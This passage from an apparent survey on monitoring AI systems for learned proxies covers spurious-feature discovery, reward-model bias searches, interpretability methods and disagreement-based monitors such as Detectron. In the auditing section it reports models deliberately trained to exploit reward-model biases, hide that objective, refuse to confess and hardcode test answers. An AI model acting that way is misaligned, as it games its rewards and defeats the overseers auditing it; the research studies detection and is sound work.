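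In both processes, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time on average and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time. These matches are independent, so both features match in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of examples, and the shares for the other combinations are calculated the same way. A method given only the pooled examples must give the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about at least one. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that any data from a process of this kind could also have come from another process with different causal features.

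The test of this example used handwritten digits coloured red or green. Shape determined the label in one dataset, and colour determined it in the other. In each, the non-causal feature matched the label in only 10% of the test pictures.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is the cause | Test accuracy when colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
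| Invariant training with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Colour was the better predictor in both training sets, so a standard classifier relied on it. Environment inference assumes that whatever the standard classifier relies on is spurious, which was right for one dataset and badly wrong for the other.

The result is a smaller problem for monitoring than for training, because monitoring only requires knowing which pair of features to compare. Comparing shape with colour would reveal the breakdown in either dataset. It wouldn't show whether the classifier was relying on the right feature, and if it was, the breakdown would be harmless.

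### What extra information solves the problem

In this case, knowing which environment each example came from is enough to tell the two processes apart. Under process A, the link between $X_2$ and the label changes between the two environments, while the link between $X_1$ and the label stays the same. Under process B, the reverse is true.

If nobody recorded the environments, other information $Z$, such as the time or place of each example, can sometimes replace them. Lin and colleagues' method learns a rule $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to sort the examples into environments. It looks for the sorting that makes spurious features most unstable, and trains a model to avoid unstable features. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known. The method's guarantee requires the causal features $X_v$ to satisfy

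$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

for every sorting rule, and each spurious feature $X_s$ to satisfy

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0$$

for at least one. In other words, knowing the environment must add nothing to the causal features, but it must add something to each spurious one. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are both sufficient and necessary for their method. Sorting examples by their own features and labels, as environment inference does, can violate the first condition.

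More annotations helped in their test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise smiles, which the researchers had made correlate with gender. Standard training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst case. Their method did no better with one extra annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3% with seven. Invariant training that used the gender labels reached 75.0%.

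The designers still have to choose $Z$ sensibly. In a test of classifying land cover from satellite data, accuracy in Africa, which the training data excluded, was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

No choice of $Z$ would work in ordinary CoinRun levels, because the coin is beside the wall however the levels are sorted, so the second condition fails. The extra information has to include some variation in the correlation or come from outside the training data.

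### Asking people to recognise the proxy

People can recognise some proxies even when no example in the data counts against them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) reports that classifiers trained on ImageNet labelled pictures of empty bird feeders as hummingbirds. In the training set, hummingbird feeders appeared only in pictures labelled as hummingbirds, so relying on them caused no training errors. The researchers note that test performance can't reveal errors of this kind.

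They split a classifier's score for each class into components that captured how the training pictures of that class varied, and selected ten per class. For each component, a labeller saw the five training pictures that scored highest on it and a synthetic picture generated to maximise it. The labeller marked the component as spurious if these pictures consistently showed something other than the class.

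Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. That is about 3% of the 10,000 components, so most of the work was rejecting harmless candidates. The researchers had no complete list of true spurious features, so they couldn't calculate recall.

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make a classifier predict the class. To check this, they searched 9 million other pictures for ones that showed the feature without the object. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 pictures that at least two of four classifiers mislabelled. The features also misled classifiers other than the one used to find them, so a list made for one system can help with another trained on the same data.

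Only about 15% of the hummingbird pictures clearly showed a feeder, and this variation made it possible to isolate the feeder as a component. The wall in CoinRun would not vary in this way.

### Asking a language model for suspects

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to suggest spurious features. Ravuru and Srivastava gave the training texts, without their labels, to a language model and asked it for surface patterns that the task didn't logically require. For each pattern, the model also wrote a short code test that could be run on every text.

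The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The program kept patterns that correlated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checked whether the classifier chose that label too often for texts that contained the pattern but had a different correct label. Finally, a language model edited the pattern out of some texts without changing their correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the program counted the pattern as one the classifier used.

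These steps recovered known shortcuts, such as treating negation as a sign of contradiction. Toxic online comments give a rough idea of recall, because people had already listed eight demographic identities whose mention correlates with toxicity. The program's ten patterns covered six of them and missed "male" and "female". The ten single words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults, so they covered none of the identities.

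The method could miss a proxy that always accompanies the target. The check on texts with a different correct label needs counterexamples, which such a proxy doesn't provide. An optional filter also discards patterns that occur in nearly every text with a given label, because they probably define it, and this could remove the proxy too. The editing step would still work because it creates the missing counterexample, so someone looking for this kind of proxy should probably edit the promising candidates directly, whatever the earlier checks show. The patterns must also be simple enough to express as code, which excludes many matters of topic or style.

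*SpurLens* (2025) describes a simpler ranking for models that process both text and images. It scores each candidate cue by how much better the model recognises an object when the cue is also in the picture. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this score measures only correlation, since pictures with and without the cue may differ in other ways.

### Biases in reward models

Reward models are a natural target for these methods because developers train language models to score highly on them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found problems with answer length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found biases towards answer order and the styles of particular models.

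*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searched for such biases without a fixed list. A language model suggested features that might raise the reward model's score, based on a set of answers and their scores. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature, and the researchers kept features that raised the score but made the answer worse according to a separate judge model. The language model then proposed variations on the best candidates, and the process repeated.

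One search began with a single typo in the sampled answers. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with spelling mistakes, but trying variations on that feature led to triple spaces between words, which raised scores. Few designers would have listed triple spaces as a feature to check. Some effects applied only to certain requests. For example, the reward model scored lists much higher in how-to guides, but not in general.

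To test recall, Wang and colleagues added preferences for three features, such as opening with "Sure", and checked whether the language model suggested those features. The model did best when a good share of the answers had the feature and a good share didn't. Each estimate came from only ten trials, but the pattern fits the general difficulty with features that are always present.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another, using the reward model's responses to edited answers. Each explanation was tested by adding the behaviour it said was favoured to the worse answer and removing that behaviour from the better one. Between 38% and 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. Most explanations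 therefore failed at least one test, though some failures may be due to clumsy edits rather than wrong explanations.

### What the monitor receives

The monitor receives a list of suspect features, usually ranked by how strongly they correlate with the label or affect the system. A short list reduces the number of comparisons. In the earlier calculation, where the monitor can measure the intended goal, comparing the goal with ten suspects would take about 25 episodes instead of 43. More importantly, the monitor would ignore harmless changes in the other 989 features.

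Some suspects will be harmless because the system doesn't use them.

| Suspects | Number tested | Number confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, BERT classifier | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa classifier | 10 | 6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT classifier | 13 | 0 |
| Biases of one reward model | 17 | 10 |

The first three rows come from Ravuru and Srivastava, and the last from Wang and colleagues, who required both that the reward model prefer the feature and that the judge disapprove of it. The two sentence-pair classifiers had the same training data but used different features, so designers have to test the particular system they deploy. A high correlation rank doesn't show that a classifier uses a feature. One combination of words multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten, yet neither classifier relied on it. In the film reviews, the suspected features were mostly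 words that express the sentiment itself, and removing them while keeping the sentiment made almost no difference, so a monitor that watched those 13 features would have raised only false alarms.

The list doesn't help when deployment breaks a correlation that isn't on it. If "male" stopped predicting toxicity, a monitor tracking the ten patterns from the toxic comments would probably miss the change.

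Using the list to correct a system can also make part of the list out of date. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, so monitoring length alone would have shown an improvement, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the true reward is known. They recommend measuring several features in the answers the model gives after training.

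## Can interpretability tools identify the proxy inside the model?

Interpretability research examines what a network computes internally, so it can reveal a proxy even when the proxy matches the intended goal on every training example. In one experiment with such data, switching off the internal features that people judged irrelevant raised a classifier's accuracy from 62% to 88%. But a monitor has to compare the proxy with the intended goal, and a network that has learned the proxy may not represent the goal at all.

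To build a monitor this way, designers would find the internal features that drive the system's behaviour and judge which of them have nothing to do with the intended goal. The monitor would then watch for situations where the intended and unintended features would lead to different behaviour. Experiments so far mostly cover finding and judging the features.

### Coins and cheese

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It grouped the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, into a small number of features. It then used attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the critic's estimate of future reward. Several features corresponded to objects in the game, including buzzsaws, which lowered the critic's estimate, and coins, which raised it.

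To check this analysis, the researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited agent must therefore still have been detecting some buzzsaws in ways the analysis had missed.

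A designer who saw the coin feature raise the estimate might have concluded that the agent had learned the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues later ran the same network on a slightly different version of the game, in levels where the coin had been moved, and the agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. In ordinary levels the coin is always near the end wall, so a feature that appears to detect coins may respond to a coin and a wall together. The original study contains a hint of this, because the critic's estimate briefly jumped from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

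The researchers suggest that interpretable features tend to arise only where the training data are diverse. When they trained a model on 100 levels, two of them judged an average of 20% of its features interpretable, compared with 84% for a model trained on 100,000 levels. Their ratings were subjective, and they call the hypothesis highly unproven. If the hypothesis is right, proxies are especially hard to find by looking for interpretable features, because proxies persist where the training data lack variety. CoinRun, for example, varies the positions of saws and platforms from level to level but always puts the coin at the end of the level.

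*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result for a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Three distances, including the one from the agent's decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent had therefore learned both the proxy and the intended goal, and which one it followed depended partly on the maze.

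Halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move in 40% of mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a location they chose. Moving the actual cheese still had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

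An agent that pursues the wrong goal can therefore still represent the right one. A monitor for this agent could read the cheese's position from the 11 channels and raise an alarm whenever the cheese was far from the corner. Mini and colleagues used the channels to steer the agent but didn't build such a monitor. The network may have learned to locate the cheese because the cheese's position varied a little in training, which would fit the diversity hypothesis.

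### Sorting a classifier's features by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a procedure called SHIFT for finding and removing unintended features. It starts from the problem that a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at some point in the first network as a sum of features:

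$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ and a strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ that depends on the input. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is what the features do not capture. Training the SAE with a penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero for any given input, which tends to make the active features easier to interpret.

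To find the features that matter, the researchers estimate how much some measure $m$ of the classifier's performance would change if they switched a feature off:

$$m(x \mid do(f_i = 0)) - m(x) \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

The approximation avoids running the network separately for every feature. In practice, the gradient was averaged over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero to make the approximation more accurate.

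Researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short professional biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers found 67 important features and interpreted each one by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

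| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original training set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time. The original classifier's scores imply that it followed gender in about three quarters of the biographies where gender and profession conflicted.

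SHIFT requires a person to recognise which features are irrelevant to the task, but it doesn't require counterexamples or a list of suspected proxies. The features must be understandable, and when the researchers tried individual neurons instead, they could interpret essentially none of them. The SAEs also left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so inspecting the features would have missed a proxy represented only in that part. Checking 67 features by hand is easy, but a larger model doing a more complicated task may use far more.

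A monitor could use the sorted features without changing the classifier. In a biography of a female professor, the gender features push the classifier towards "nurse" and the profession features push it towards "professor". The monitor would add up each group's contributions and raise an alarm when the two totals favoured different answers. An unfamiliar writing style wouldn't cause an alarm unless it produced such a conflict. Marks and colleagues didn't test this use, but it looks feasible here because Pythia had already learned about professions from ordinary text, so the intended features were available in the model.

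### Recognising a proxy that nobody suspects

The people who sorted the features in the SHIFT experiment had built the training set themselves, so they knew that gender was the proxy. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested older interpretability methods on people who didn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, each of which always indicated one particular class. They then compared three kinds of explanation:

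- attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output
- concept activation, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept that the user specifies
- training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a decision

Attribution maps highlighted the tag even when the classifier didn't use it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The simplest type of map scored 0.71 for a dog-breed classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. For hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56, respectively.

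Concept activation was more reliable when someone tested for the right concept. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur. If nobody tested for the tag, the scores for the other concepts were much the same as a normal classifier's.

The researchers also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only one group that there might be spurious signals. The medians below are for classifiers that relied on a spurious signal.

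| Explanation shown | Group without a warning | Group with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Some of that hesitation may have been general distrust, because people who saw training-point rankings also gave a sound classifier a median rating of 3. Only concept activation combined with a warning brought the median below the middle of the scale.

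*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanations when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. The results of Adebayo and colleagues also don't carry over directly to SAEs, which produce a list of features without anyone naming a concept first. But a person still has to spot what is wrong in the list, and their study suggests that this is harder than it seems to someone who knows the answer.

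### Audits of language models

Researchers have since run blind tests on language models. In a 2025 auditing game, one team trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and conceal this. Other teams then tried to discover the hidden objective using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the team that failed was the one without access to the training data, and concludes that success relied heavily on this access. The game is therefore weak evidence of how much interpretability tools can do by themselves, which matters most for outside auditors, who may lack the training data that designers usually have.

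Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or opposing AI regulation, and further training had taught it not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

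| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated generation of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer) | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

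The three most successful tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The benefit of tools that use internal activations depended on how the researchers had trained the models. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% for models that had learned it from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success rates by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

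SAEs did help in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 run out of 16. With an SAE that revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8, and with automated prefilling, in 15. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests, the SAE revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never guessed that the model cheated. Steering towards honesty produced false leads, because the models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't engage in.

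These rates are hard to apply to learned proxies. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours with narrow additional training, which they say may make them easier to find than problems that arise more diffusely. Training the models not to confess made the task harder, but a suitable conversation could still bring out the hidden behaviour. A perfect proxy behaves like the intended goal in every familiar situation, so an auditor has to think of a new situation that distinguishes them. The researchers expect that better investigators will make fuller use of what the tools reveal. Ten guesses would be acceptable for a monitor, since comparing the intended goal with ten suspected proxies takes few episodes.

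### Policies that people can read

Designers can avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting a network by training a policy that people can read directly. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained policies that were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of if-then tests. One case study used DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must get past lava to reach a goal square. The lava and the goal were always in the same places during training.

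The tree solved the training level, but when Marton read its rules, they amounted to keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall, and not stepping into lava. As these rules implied, the agent got stuck when Marton moved the goal and the lava. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights. Marton then trained a new tree on random positions, and it learned to recognise the goal and walk to it, and solved the random levels.

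The tree has to be the policy that runs, because copying a trained neural network into a tree can change its behaviour considerably. In one environment with lava, a network averaged a reward of 0.76 and a five-level tree copied from it averaged 0.46, so someone reading that tree would have been studying a different policy.

DistShift is also unusually easy to interpret. The agent's observations list the object in each nearby square, so every test in the tree refers to a named object. A tree that tested individual pixels of a CoinRun image would be much harder to understand.

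### When the intended goal is missing

In Marton's description, the first tree's rules never refer to the goal square. A person who knows the task notices this omission immediately. A monitor with access only to the features the tree used could detect the wall but not the goal's location.

The same problem can arise in any system that has learned a proxy. Let $h(x)$ be the system's internal activations in situation $x$. If $h(x)$ is the same in a safe situation and a distinguishing one, any monitor that uses only $h(x)$ must produce the same output in both, so it will either miss the failure or raise a false alarm. Real activations are rarely identical, but the difference may be too small for a monitor to detect.

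A trained system must represent the proxy in some form to act on it, but it doesn't have to represent the intended goal if the proxy already earns the full reward. Whether it represents the goal anyway seems to depend on what else it has learned. The maze agent represented the cheese, and Pythia represented professions, but the results of Trinh and colleagues suggest that their CoinRun agent didn't represent the coin in a usable way.

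Knowing only the proxy still makes monitoring easier, because it shortens the search for the correlation to monitor as much as knowing only the intended goal does. But the features compared with the proxy must include the goal, and the goal may be missing if they all come from inside the system.

This limitation is especially clear in monitors that track a model's explanations. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposes comparing the distribution of explanations in deployment with that in training, using Shapley values. These divide a prediction among the input features by averaging the effect of adding each feature over all possible orders. If $S_j(f,x)$ is the share of feature $j$ in model $f$'s prediction for input $x$, the shares satisfy

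$$\sum_j S_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Two inputs with different predictions must therefore have different explanations. Inputs with the same prediction can also have different explanations, so monitoring explanations can reveal changes that monitoring predictions would miss. Suppose a model predicts $x_1 + x_2$, and in training $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 while $x_2$ lies between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap in deployment, the distribution of predictions stays the same, but how much each feature contributes to them changes.

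*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same argument and describes this method as detecting changes that interact with the model. That should reduce false alarms, because a new background colour that the model ignores won't affect its explanations.

Unfortunately, a coin the model ignores won't affect the explanations either. In the earlier example, where the designers want A and the agent pursues B, suppose the model's output is B. A's share is then always zero. B's share is 0.5 when B is present and −0.5 when it is absent. B is equally common in training and deployment, so the explanations have the same distribution in both.

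One version of Shapley values avoids this. When it leaves a feature out, it estimates the feature's value from its correlations with the others in training, so A receives credit for predicting B. In training, the shares of A and B are always equal, at 0.25 each or −0.25 each. If A is present without B, A's share is 0.25 and B's is −0.75. Because the shares now differ, a monitor could detect the change from a single episode. But this works only if someone has listed A as a feature and estimated how A and B were related, which is information about the data and not about the inside of the model.

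### Taking the intended goal from another model

If the system doesn't represent the intended goal, a separate model with richer features might. For example, a general vision model could locate the coin in CoinRun, and a monitor could compare the coin's position with what the agent's own features reveal about its proxy. Trinh and colleagues provide some support for this, since their controller with access to the raw image learned to respond to moved coins.

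The second model needs different training data. If it were trained only on ordinary CoinRun levels, it would be no more likely than the agent to separate the coin from the wall. Neuhaus and colleagues found a similar problem with photographs, where spurious features that misled one ImageNet classifier also misled others.

A richer model also doesn't show which of its features is the intended goal, so someone has to choose it. This choice is easy in a video game, and it reduces the search to a single pair. The smaller search matters most for an agent that has to judge one episode at a time, because searching every pair would hardly ever detect the change from a single episode.

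Even with both halves available, the comparison can be complicated. If the proxy is a habit such as "move right", the monitor has to predict where the habit will take the agent and check whether it will touch the coin. (Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid such comparisons by flagging outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processing.)

If the goal is honest advice, designers might search a large language model for a feature that represents honesty. They would then have to check that the feature doesn't merely represent sounding honest. Being honest and sounding honest probably go together in most of the examples they could use for this check, so the monitor could end up tracking a proxy too.

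## Can disagreement between models reveal decoupling without naming the proxy?

A system that has learned a proxy may not represent the intended goal at all, but another model fitted to the same training data might. Disagreement monitors therefore keep several models that all fit the training data and raise an alarm when the models give different answers to a new input. Nobody has to know what the proxy is or which model follows it. The monitor works well if the set includes a model that learned the intended goal and few that learned irrelevant alternatives, but both conditions are hard to meet.

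### Three hypotheses about CoinRun

Suppose a monitor for CoinRun uses two hypotheses about the goal, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall". In ordinary levels, both goals require the agent to move right. If the coin lies on a ledge halfway along, the goals require different moves, and the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the coin comes into view. If only the background changes, both goals still require the agent to move right, so the monitor raises no alarm. With these two hypotheses, the monitor handles both changes correctly.

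But many other hypotheses fit the training levels equally well. One is "get the coin on backgrounds from training, and otherwise stand still".

| Level | Get the coin | Reach the wall | Get the coin, but only on training backgrounds | Alarm with the first two hypotheses | Alarm with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Go right | Go right | Go right | No | No |
| Coin on a ledge | Go to the ledge | Go right | Go to the ledge | Yes | Yes |
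| New background | Go right | Go right | Stand still | No | Yes |

Adding the third hypothesis makes the monitor raise an alarm at a harmless change. The training data contained no new backgrounds, so it can't rule that hypothesis out.

Let $f$ be the deployed system, $h^*$ a model that pursues the intended goal, and $H$ the monitor's set of models. The monitor raises an alarm at input $x$ if any $h$ in $H$ gives a different answer from $f(x)$. If $H$ contains $h^*$, the monitor can't miss a failure, because $h^*$ disagrees with $f$ whenever $f$ departs from the intended goal. An alarm is unnecessary when $f$ and $h^*$ agree but another member of $H$ disagrees. Adding members can therefore prevent misses but never remove an unnecessary alarm. If $H$ contained every rule that fits the training data, then for every new input some member would disagree with $f$, and the monitor would flag everything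 new.

So choosing the set of models amounts to choosing which correlations to watch, even if nobody writes them down. With neural networks, designers make this choice indirectly through the architecture, the training method and any artificial variation they add to the training data.

### How Detectron trains models to disagree

Several networks trained in the usual way may all learn the same proxy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method for classifiers that instead trains new models to disagree with the deployed one. Given labelled training data $P$ and an unlabelled batch $Q$ of new inputs, it trains a second classifier $g$, often called a critic, to answer correctly on $P$ and contradict the deployed classifier $f$ on $Q$. This should be hard if the new inputs resemble the training data, and easy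 if the training data do not determine the right answers on $Q$.

With two classes, the critic can learn to contradict $f$ from flipped labels. With $N$ classes there are several ways to disagree, so Ginsberg and colleagues use a disagreement loss. If the critic gives class $c$ a probability of $\hat{y}_c$, the loss on a new input is

$$\tilde{\ell}(g(x), f(x)) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log \hat{y}_c.$$

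It is lowest when the critic gives no probability to the deployed classifier's answer and divides it equally among the others. The full training objective adds the ordinary classification loss $\ell$ on the training data:

$$\frac{1}{|P \cup Q|}\left(\sum_{(x,y) \in P} \ell(g(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x \in Q} \tilde{\ell}(g(x), f(x))\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{|Q|+1}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ gives the training data priority. With ten new inputs, each disagreement counts for 1/11 of a training example, and all ten together count for 10/11, so getting one more training example wrong would outweigh contradicting $f$ on the whole batch. This priority isn't strictly guaranteed, because the critic minimises logarithmic losses rather than the number of wrong answers. In the experiments, training also stopped if accuracy on held-out familiar data fell by more than 5%.

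Detectron trains up to five critics in turn. Each is trained to disagree with $f$ only on the inputs where all earlier critics agreed with $f$. The disagreement rate $\phi_Q$ is the share of the batch on which at least one critic disagrees with $f$.

This rate means little by itself, because a critic that trains for long enough can learn to disagree with $f$ on almost anything. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure, 100 times by default, on batches of the same size from the training distribution that neither $f$ nor the critics have trained on. It raises an alarm if $\phi_Q$ exceeds the 95th percentile of the resulting rates, so the chance of an alarm should be about 5% if the distribution hasn't changed. A second version of the test averages the probabilities from $f$ and the critics for each input, calculates the entropy of that average, and compares the distribution of entropies on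 the new inputs with the distribution on the held-out inputs.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three changes in data known to reduce accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs in the same classes as CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and the UCI Heart Disease data contain patient records from several health systems. The table gives the share of 100 ten-input batches in which each method detected the change.

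| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 10% | 2% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 14% | 13% |
| Best of the other methods | 24% | 42% | 15% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 97% | 24% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 97% | 45% |

With 50 inputs, the entropy version of Detectron detected 92% of the changes in CIFAR-10.1 and all of them in the other two datasets. The most informative comparison is probably with the ordinary ensemble on Camelyon17, since both methods count disagreements. The ensemble's disagreement rate revealed the change in 13% of batches of 50 slides, and Detectron's revealed it in 96%. The independently trained networks evidently missed much of the disagreement that was possible.

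These experiments include no harmless changes, so they don't show that Detectron ignores them. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only to batches from the training distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues mention that Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a classifier trained on pictures of light-skinned celebrities received pictures of people with other skin tones. They warn that such alarms could discourage the use of a model in new populations. They don't report the classifier's accuracy on those pictures, so it is unclear whether the alarm was justified.

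Another difficulty is that in CoinRun, a Detectron critic might learn to disagree based on the background more easily than based on the coin. It can use any feature to disagree, relevant or not, and a colour that fills the screen is easier to learn than the position of one small object.

Ginsberg and colleagues partly address this by requiring the critic to train with the same regularisation and artificial variation as the original model. If the designers randomly recoloured the backgrounds during training, the critic must also perform well on recoloured levels, which makes it harder for the critic to learn a rule that applies only to the training backgrounds. The designers don't have to name the proxy, but they do have to know in advance which changes don't matter, such as background colour.

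### A flaw in the disagreement loss

The loss that Detectron uses can also fail to produce disagreement when disagreement would be optimal. The critic should maximise how much more often it disagrees with $f$ on new inputs than on familiar ones, but counting disagreements gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, so Detectron uses a stand-in loss. Rosenfeld and Garg use a different stand-in to estimate a classifier's error on new data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither loss is Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes, so a critic can minimise either one perfectly, even with unlimited data and flexibility, without maximising the difference in disagreement.

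An example with ten classes shows why. Suppose that, at a certain input, the training data give half as much weight to agreeing with $f$ as the new data give to disagreeing. The critic should disagree. But Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives $f$'s answer a probability of 1/3 and splits the rest equally among the other nine classes, which get 2/27, or about 7%, each. The critic therefore still agrees with $f$, because $f$'s answer is the most likely one. With $N$ classes, the critic wrongly agrees whenever the weight on agreeing is between $1/(N-1)$ and 1 times the weight on disagreeing.

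Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with

$$-\log\left(1 - \hat{y}_{f(x)}\right),$$

which penalises only the probability of the original answer. The critic can then give the whole of the remaining 2/3 to a single alternative, which becomes its answer. They prove that this loss, combined with the ordinary classification loss, is consistent for any number of classes. The proof seems to need an extra condition, though. Since the new loss is indifferent to how the critic divides the remaining probability, an equal division among the nine alternatives minimises it too, and the critic would still agree with $f$. The correction removes the pressure towards that solution without ruling it out.

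The new loss helped in practice. A rerun of Detectron on the heart disease data used five levels of severity instead of two classes, because the old and new losses are equivalent for two. With the new loss, the AUROC for distinguishing changed and unchanged batches rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. In a separate comparison over 130 combinations of models and shifts, the new loss found at least as much disagreement as Rosenfeld and Garg's in almost 80% of cases.

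When used to monitor learned proxies, a critic that is better at finding disagreement should be less likely to overlook the coin, but it should also be more likely to find disagreement about a new background. The experiment compared changed batches with unchanged ones, so it can't show how much the second effect matters.

### D3M and the maximum disagreement rate

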